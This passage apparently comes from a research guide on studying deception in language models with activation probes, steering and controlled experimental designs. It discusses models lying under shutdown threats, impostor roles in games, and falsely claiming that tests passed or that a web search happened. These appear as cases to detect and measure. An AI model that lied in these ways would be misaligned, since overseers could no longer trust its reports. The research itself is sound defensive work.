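Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested two methods that try to replace worked examples with a vector. A model can learn a task, such as giving antonyms, from five examples in its prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to the model's activation on a prompt without any. A task vector is an activation from a run with examples, and the researcher substitutes it for the model's own activation. The study covered 11 tasks and many models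 with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters.

With the original settings, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy the model had with five examples in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over every layer, strengths from 0.5 to 64, and between 2 and 1,024 heads raised this share to 52%. Task vectors reached the same level in 35% of combinations after a search over layers. These figures are generous because the researchers report the best result they found for each combination. Even so, the best function vector didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy in almost a quarter of combinations.

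The best layer varied widely, and so did the number of heads. In one Mistral model, a vector for naming capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, even though function vectors are based on the idea that a few heads carry the task information. On average, post-trained models did better with function vectors and worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no clear explanation for the differences.

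They did not measure how far the steered activations were from natural ones, so it is unclear whether divergence caused the failures. A vector can also fail because it is at the wrong layer, because it is too weak, or because the model never stored the task in that form. Their results show that a steering effect in one model is poor evidence about another. The results also make a positive result after a wide search harder to interpret, because the search selects for the right answer whether or not the model reaches it in a natural way.

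### What an experimenter should report

The most direct check is to measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones at the same layer, and to compare that with the distance between two natural samples. The altered and natural activations should both come from the setting the conclusion is about. If a study is about lies in ordinary chats, for example, activations from web text are the wrong reference. Distance alone did not reveal the hidden pathway in the ReLU example, so it also helps to report which parts of the model respond to the intervention but not to natural text.

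A dose response shows how the effect changes with the strength of the intervention. In the ReLU example, adding a small fraction of the vector to case 2 immediately raises the total through unit 1. In case 1, nothing happens until the fraction passes two-thirds, when unit 3 switches on. At twice the original strength, unit 3 also provides half of the total in case 2, so an effect that starts through a natural pathway can come partly through a hidden one at higher strengths. A sudden jump justifies a closer look but doesn't prove there is a problem, because natural units have thresholds too.

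A random vector of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. The *VERS* experiment on doubt included this control, and the inserted-word experiment used an unrelated concept for a similar purpose. Such controls show that the direction matters, but not that the model normally uses it, because a misleading direction found by a search would also have a larger effect than a random one.

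The researcher should also repeat the intervention in several contexts, including some where it should have no effect. *PatchBench* (2026) tests four steering methods this way, using 50 prompts on which each model failed, similar prompts, and a general knowledge test. Position also matters in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction that separates true from false answers at the start can reverse later, so a steering vector tested only on opening questions may have a different effect by the twentieth turn.

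## Designs that control the environment and leave the model free

Researchers can often avoid both forcing the model's text and altering its activations by fixing the prompt, the tool results or the rules of a game and letting the model sample its own words. Each of the main designs leaves a different confound.

| Design | What stays fixed | What the model chooses | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
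| One scenario, many samples | The whole prompt | The whole response | Most cases of a behaviour may come from a few scenarios |
| Resampled last turn | A conversation up to the user's last message | The next response | Another model may have written the earlier replies |
| Paired prompt edit | The prompt, apart from one change | The response to each version | One edit can change several things |
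| Simulated tools | The task and the way tools respond | Actions and words | Tool results may be unrealistic, and runs drift apart |
| Rule-bound game | Rules and roles | Moves and statements | Role and behaviour tend to coincide |
| Shared sampling noise | The random numbers used for sampling | The text, given those numbers | The result depends on how the noise enters |

### One scenario, many samples

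The simplest procedure is to write a scenario, sample many responses, then label them and replay them through the model to record activations. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) applies this procedure to a single decision in a social deduction game. The model is secretly the Fascist Leader, and a synthetic transcript takes the game to round 6, where the other players demand that it reveal its side. It can admit the truth and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal. The model generates its answer freely, but it did not play any of the earlier rounds.

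Because the prompt is the same in every run, the activation at its last token is also the same. If the model lies in 30 of 100 runs, a probe at that position receives 100 identical inputs with 30 positive labels, so it can't separate the lies from the truths. Trained on several scenarios, the probe could at most learn how likely a lie is in each. Activations within one scenario start to differ only after the model has sampled different tokens.

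This design needs many runs when the behaviour is rare. If a model lies in 2% of runs, collecting 200 lies takes about 200/0.02 = 10,000 runs. The number of lies in 10,000 runs has a standard deviation of 14, so a researcher who wants a 95% chance of getting at least 200 needs about 11,200 runs. Seeing no lies in a small sample is also weak evidence that the model never lies. A model that lies in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of producing no lies in 300 runs.

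### Selection bias in freely written examples

In the chess example from Hopkins and colleagues, only the lies followed a threat. A milder imbalance can arise when the model decides which runs contain a lie. Suppose a researcher runs two scenarios 1,000 times each, one with a threat of shutdown and one without. The model lies in 20% of runs with the threat and 1% of runs without it. Of the 210 lies, 200 (95%) follow a threat, compared with 800 of the 1,790 truths (45%). A probe that detected only the threat would have an AUROC of about 0.75 for separating lies from truths.

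The researcher can remove this difference by taking equal numbers of lies and truths from each scenario. But the scenario without a threat has only ten lies, so the researcher must either discard most of the data or take most of the final set from the other scenario, a choice that forced pairs make unnecessary.

Matching by scenario doesn't remove every kind of selection. If the model reasons longer when it lies, the two groups will still differ in length. Discarding runs that are hard to label adds more selection, because the remaining lies are the obvious ones.

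### Keeping a conversation and resampling the last turn

A researcher can also start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They sampled users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders labelled the replies. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real use and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

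The method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it in 7 of the 13. But on the main preregistered score, the method did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

The earlier replies in these conversations are off-policy for the new model. To measure the effect, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's release and from its own. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 times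 per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. This error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments.

This suggests that foreign replies earlier in a conversation matter less than inaccurate tools and software, at least between closely related models. But the two sets of conversations also had different user messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. It also measured behaviour rather than activations, which could change without affecting how often the model misbehaves.

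Real conversations solve much of the problem of inputs that look like tests. When GPT-5.2 judged whole transcripts, it classed 5.12% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use and at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional evaluations. But GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in these conversations, so the result doesn't show whether another model's replies would arouse suspicion. Researchers can rule that out by keeping only conversations that stop after the user's first message.

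People outside AI companies can use public conversations instead. OpenAI used five of its models to regenerate the last turn of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. In the study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Changing one thing in the prompt

Resampling a conversation shows what a model does, but it doesn't show why. For that, a researcher can change one part of the prompt, sample responses to both versions and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this in a system called CHIVE, developed at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It works in four steps:

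1. The model under study answers many prompts, mostly from WildChat, 30 times each.
2. Another model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits of the prompt, and samples new answers to each version.
4. An independent AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B generated explanations of a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers. The original names had apparently caused Gemma to misinterpret the arithmetic.

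An edit can change more than the researcher intends. Deleting a threatening sentence, for example, also makes the prompt shorter and perhaps friendlier. Karvonen and colleagues used AI judges to remove experiments that changed several things at once. They also excluded unstable behaviour, such as a story whose main character's name changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits.

The number of samples also matters. The researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. If both versions have a true rate of 50%, their measured rates will differ by 50 points or more about once in 7,000 comparisons with 30 samples per version, and about once in 25 with 10. Karvonen and colleagues used 10 answers per version for their training data, as does *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026),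 which applies CHIVE to a newer model. That may be acceptable in a large training set, but it is risky for a claim about a single edit.

### Whether activations reveal the cause

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether activations could replace these experiments. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the model's behaviour, and the agent estimated how likely the claim was to be true. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also make up to five calls to a tool that interprets the model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

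None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study, for predicting agents from three companies, and after an automated overnight search for better ways to use the tools. The agents took the tools' outputs into account, but the helpful outputs were offset by others that were misleading or left out the relevant information. The natural-language autoencoder's output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it included an explicit causal link between them for only 0.6% of the true claims.

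The models under study wrote these answers themselves, so forced text can't explain the failure. The agents were not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

The result covers fairly simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models deliberately trained to have quirks. They also warn that researchers often record activations after a model has acted, and a representation of past deception could be very different from an intention to deceive.

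### Simulated tools and rule-bound games

Many behaviours that interest safety researchers take several steps. For example, a model might run a command that fails and then hide the failure. To study such behaviour, the researcher fixes the task and has software or another model supply the results of the model's actions.

Williams and colleagues built such a simulator for coding work, using roughly 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' sessions with its coding agent. A language model invented the result of each tool call. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original session, the matching version of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only network services. Guessing at random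 would give 50%. The original session becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different path.

The researcher has a complete record of the facts in a game. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game of that name. Two of the seven players are impostors, who win by killing the others without being voted out. The prompt explains the rules but doesn't suggest any lies. GPT-4o-mini then scored each output for lying and deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that most other tests of deception use entirely off-policy text or push a model into a situation or persona.

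The activations came from the open model Phi-4, at layer 20 of 40, over the last ten tokens of each example. A probe trained on a separate set of contrasting examples had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. But the deception label closely matched the impostor role, which the prompt states, so a probe could have scored nearly as well by detecting the role. The games were also between Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, so Llama may have written some of the text, though it would have generated that text freely.

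To separate role from deception, a researcher needs honest impostors and lying crewmates, but crewmates rarely lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses the same game with other models, gets all 1,616 of its crewmate lies by adding an instruction to state a particular falsehood and then injecting the resulting statement. It keeps only statements on which two passes of an AI judge agree, and excludes statements by either role that mislead without making a false claim. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game in which nobody has a deceptive role, but one player has private information and can choose to share it or mislead the others. A probe then has no assigned role to detect, although the player with the information still differs from the others.

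### When the other side adapts

In a game or a long conversation, the other participants respond to what the model does. Suppose a user challenges every evasive answer, and two models both lie 40% of the time after a challenge and 10% of the time otherwise. If the first model gives evasive answers in half of its conversations and the second in a tenth, the first will lie in 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% of conversations and the second in 13%, even though both lie at the same rate after the same kind of user message.

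Activations would drift in the same way. By the fifth turn, the model that gave evasive answers would have a more hostile conversation in its context, and a probe might detect the hostility. An automated auditor, a model that questions another model to find misbehaviour, can produce this pattern because it follows up on whatever looks suspicious.

Writing the user's messages in advance removes the drift, but a scripted message may not fit the model's last reply. The researcher can instead let the conversation develop, save it at one point, and sample the next reply many times from there. Every sample then has the same on-policy history. Williams and colleagues also resample a single turn, so their method does not capture how users would adapt to the new model. Simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments.

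The drift is a confound to remove when a study compares how two models respond to a challenge, but a study estimating how often each model will lie to real users should keep it, because the drift affects that rate.

### Using the same randomness twice

Some of the difference between two runs comes from sampling. A researcher can reduce it by using the same random numbers in both. One way to sample a token is to add a random number to each token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) and take the highest total:

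$$w=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $g_i$ is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the noise is separate from the model, so the researcher can reuse it.

Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.6 before a prompt edit and 0.5 after it, and otherwise says "no". If the two runs are sampled independently, their answers differ in half of all pairs, mostly by chance. If both runs use the same sampling noise, their answers differ in only 10% of pairs, always changing from "yes" to "no". In longer texts, shared noise keeps the generated tokens the same until the edit changes the model's choice of token. Any difference between the activations on the tokens before that point comes from the edit.

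In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) examine what a particular text would have been if the researcher had altered the model before it wrote the text. They infer sampling noise that could have produced the existing text, then generate again with the altered model and the same noise. They found that common interventions had side effects. For example, steering meant to change gender also changed unrelated parts of completions.

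The answer depends on an assumption about how randomness enters. Other sampling procedures can give the same probabilities but pair the texts differently, and ordinary output can't show which pairing is right, however much of it is collected. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions. A practical limit is that the noise belongs to a position in the text, so if one version gains an extra word, the same noise then applies to different points in the two sentences. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise as an adjustable control over how closely new text resembles a reference.

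### Blocking tokens or rejecting outputs

Researchers often need answers in a fixed format so that software can label them. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by blocking tokens after the model has computed its activations at the current position. This leaves those activations unchanged, but it can affect later ones by changing which token comes next.

It can also change what the model tends to say. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has probability 0.9, or B, which has probability 0.1. After A, the model would produce a valid output only 1% of the time. After B, it would do so 90% of the time. Since both tokens can lead to a valid output, the software blocks neither, and 90% of outputs begin with A. If the researcher instead samples freely and rejects invalid outputs, the share beginning with A is

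$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.9}=\frac{0.009}{0.099}\approx 0.09$$

Only 9.9% of free outputs are valid, so getting each accepted output takes about ten samples. Rejecting invalid outputs preserves the model's own distribution over the valid ones, while blocking reverses the preference between A and B.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this distortion by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without constraints, it succeeded about 90% of the time. When they allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, success fell to 30%, because the format forced the model to write 00000 once it had chosen 0 as its first digit. In an adapted example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the model assigns equal probability to all 17 permitted strings, so 00000 should appear in one of every 17 samples, but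 with blocking it appears in half.

The correct probability of a token is proportional to

$$P(w_i\mid w_{1:i-1})\times c(w_{1:i})$$

where $c$ is the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued freely. In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Blocking effectively treats $c$ as 1 whenever a valid ending is possible. Park and colleagues estimate $c$ from earlier samples and so gradually approach the right distribution. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps rejection sampling but avoids beginnings that it has learned lead to invalid text, which makes it faster without distorting the result.

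The distortion can affect activations by making surprising text more common in the recorded answers. In the example, any valid ending after A has a probability of at most 0.01, so its tokens have a combined surprise of at least 4.6 nats. Under blocking, 90% of the recorded answers contain such an ending, compared with 9% under rejection. A probe study that uses blocking could therefore collect text that is nearly as improbable under the model as text written by an experimenter.

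Rejecting outputs that break the required format can bias the sample. If a model breaks the format more often when it lies, the accepted outputs will contain too few lies. It is often simpler to let the model answer freely and have another model extract the label. If a study must block tokens, researchers can record activations before the first position where blocking removes a substantial share of the probability.

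### Why reweighting does not rescue forced text

A similar correction might seem possible for forced text. The researcher would give each text a weight equal to its probability under the model, divided by its probability under the source that wrote it. Texts the model would often write would then count for more. For a text of $T$ tokens, the weight is

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $q_t$ is the source's. If the ratio is 0.5 at each of 50 tokens, the weight is $0.5^{50}$, or about $10^{-15}$.

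The researcher divides each weight by the total, so tiny weights do no harm if they are all equal. But small differences in the ratio at each token multiply too. A text with a ratio of 0.6 at each token gets about 9,100 times the weight of a text with a ratio of 0.5, so one or two examples could dominate a large collection. For handwritten text, nobody knows $q_t$. Weighting also can't add answers that the model would often give but that the collection lacks.

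Reweighting works better for prompts than for tokens. Suppose that 1% of users' prompts carry a high risk of misbehaviour, and the researcher makes them 20% of the sample. Each of these prompts then gets a weight of 1/20 when the researcher estimates the overall rate of misbehaviour. The model still writes every response freely, and each conversation needs only one moderate weight. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a uniform sample of one million.

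### Two models reading both models' transcripts

When a probe works on a model's own text, it may be detecting something about how the model produced the text, or something that any reader could detect. A crossed design helps separate these explanations. Two models answer the same prompts, and each reads both sets of answers, giving four combinations of reader and writer. G. and Lindsey used a larger version of this design to compare five models.

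Suppose model A has an average entropy of 0.2 nats on its own answers and 0.5 on model B's, while B has 0.3 on its own and 0.6 on A's. The average advantage for a model's own text is

$$\frac{(0.5-0.2)+(0.6-0.3)}{2}=0.3\text{ nats}$$

Averaging in this way cancels out any general difference in how predictable the two models' prose is or how confidently they read.

For lie detection, the researcher trains a separate probe on each reader, because activations from different models are not directly comparable. If B's probe detects A's lies as well as A's own probe does, the text and its context are probably enough to detect them, and there is little reason to think that A's probe detects a choice to lie. If A's probe does better, A may just be the stronger reader, in which case its probe should also do better on B's lies.

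Karvonen and colleagues used the same logic when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each to predict how prompt edits would affect its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model has private access to the causes of its behaviour.

A crossed design still can't show that a difference comes from authorship alone, because a model's own answers also match its style and its usual choices. Either match may produce an advantage for those answers.

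### A protocol for one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations can predict that a coding assistant is about to falsely claim its tests passed. The researcher can use simulated tools to set the test results and let the model write its own reports.

1. Prepare 400 coding tasks that end with a short report on whether the tests passed. Let the model work freely on each task until it runs the tests.
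2. Create two versions of the test result, one in which the tests pass and one in which they time out. The model's report comes immediately after this result, so the edit leaves no earlier text by the model that no longer fits.
3. Sample 30 reports for each version and label them against the result. In a separate copy of the conversation, ask the model what the test command returned, and exclude tasks where it misread the result.
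4. Replay the complete token sequence, including the system prompt and any hidden reasoning. Record activations at the last token before the model's turn and, if it reasons first, at the last token before the report. Analyse activations on the report itself separately.
5. Train the probe on timed-out runs from some of the tasks, fix its threshold, and test it on the remaining tasks.

All 30 samples share one activation at the last token before the model's turn, so its label has to be the rate of false claims for that task. After the reasoning, the activations differ, so each can have the label of the report that follows it.

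If 2% of reports after a timeout are false, 12,000 reports will contain about 240 false ones. That may be enough to train a probe on activations recorded after the reasoning, but it isn't enough to measure the rate for each task. Even if every task had a true rate of 2%, more than half would show no false reports in 30 samples. The researcher can take more samples from the tasks that had false reports and estimate their rates from the new samples only. Including the original samples would inflate the estimates, because tasks that happened to produce more false reports than usual were more likely to be selected.

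The runs in which the tests passed serve as a control. Among the timed-out runs, a probe could succeed by detecting that the model is about to write "passed". When the tests did pass, the same words are true, so a probe for false claims should give them low scores. Comparing the results with those from a second model that reads the same transcripts shows how much depends on the assistant's own activations.

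Forcing is better for testing whether the model represents a claim as false while reading it. The researcher can insert "All tests passed" after both the passing and the failing test result and compare activations on those words. Free generation would supply few false examples, and their wording would vary. Forced text also suits a detector that will monitor other models' transcripts, since the detector will then be used on text the model did not write.

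When the model writes too few false reports to train a probe, researchers can train it on forced reports and test it on the false reports that the model writes freely. If 2% of reports are false, 1,000 runs yield about 20 for the test. For a probe with a true detection rate of 80%, the standard error of the measured rate is then about 9 percentage points. A test of that size can identify a probe that misses most false reports, but it can't distinguish between two good ones.
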